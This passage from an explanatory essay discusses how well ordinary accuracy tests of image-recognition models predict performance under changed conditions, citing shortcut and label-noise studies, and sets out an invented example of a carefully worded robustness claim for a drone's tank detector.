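| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small photographs of objects | The same kind with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
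| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

This is strong evidence that ordinary tests have some value, and the satellite result is fairly close to military work. If an army knows how 20 older models performed in a new region, it could use the line to predict how the next model will do there.

The line predicts how models will rank in new conditions more reliably than how much accuracy they will lose. Accuracy usually fell after the change, and a tester needs labelled images from the new conditions to measure the drop. The pattern also failed in some of Miller and colleagues' tests. Models that detected tumours with 95 percent accuracy in tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the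 spread.

Shortcuts can even reverse the relationship. In the desert example, the sand rule scored 95 percent in the desert, against 90 for the shape rule, but only 50 percent in the forest, where the shape rule still scored 90. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most standard test collections don't contain this kind of change. The images differ from those in training, but the shortcut still works well enough that a model relying on it scores well. On this view, the neat line partly reflects which changes researchers happened to collect.

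Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained models on satellite images in which the region of the world helped to predict the label, and corrupted each label with a probability of 50 percent. Among the models that had memorised all of these labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on a test set where region no longer helped. The usual positive relationship returned when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors. A 50 percent corruption rate is extreme, but inconsistent labelling is a real problem in military collections, as Project Maven's volunteers showed.

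An average score can also hide groups of images on which the better model does worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test collections for groups on which models with higher scores on their original data had lower scores. Some groups made up more than half of the changed test set. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, said that the best model on average could be the worst on 6 to 75 percent of the new data. A search designed to find such reversals will find some by luck, so these figures are not evidence of typical failure rates. But the groups shared recognisable content. For example, chest X-ray models that had improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions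 around the lungs.

For targeting, the cause of the change matters most. A new region or year may shift many cues slightly, in which case the model with the better ordinary score is probably the better choice. An enemy who repaints trucks deliberately changes one cue, and none of the changes in Miller and colleagues' table involved an opponent. A buyer who expects repainting should give more weight to a test with repainted vehicles than to another point of accuracy on unaltered ones.

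### Wording a claim

The claim "the detector is robust" is too vague to test. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, suggest asking which aspect of performance should stay stable, and against what kind of change. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, add that a claim needs a criterion for acceptable performance, and that evidence about one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to another. Most of the 128 practitioners they surveyed supported the requirements, but nobody has yet tested whether audits based on them work better.

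An invented claim for a drone's detector might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.1, running on the drone's own computer |
| Date | Flights in March 2026 |
| Conditions | Daylight, farmland without snow, 100 to 150 metres, plain paint or leaf netting |
| Metric | Recall and false alarms per hour, at a confidence threshold of 0.5 |
| Requirement | At least 85 percent recall at every site, and no more than one false alarm in ten hours |
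| Sample | 300 passes over 20 T-72s at six sites, and 40 hours of footage without vehicles |
| Result | 94 percent recall, from 86 to 98 percent by site, and three false alarms |
| Not tested | Snow, dusk, striped paint, adversarial patterns |

The number of tanks and sites matters as much as the number of passes, because passes over the same tank aren't independent. The range of results across sites shows a commander the variation that an average of 94 percent would hide. A list of untested conditions is always incomplete, but it stops a reader from assuming that the detector can handle snow just because snow isn't mentioned.

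The date and version limit how long the claim stays useful. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that armies buy hardware over decades, while the AI models on it may need to change within days or hours. After an update to version 4.2, engineers can rerun stored images overnight, but they can't repeat 300 flights. The new claim should therefore state which results come from version 4.2 and which from the version it replaced.
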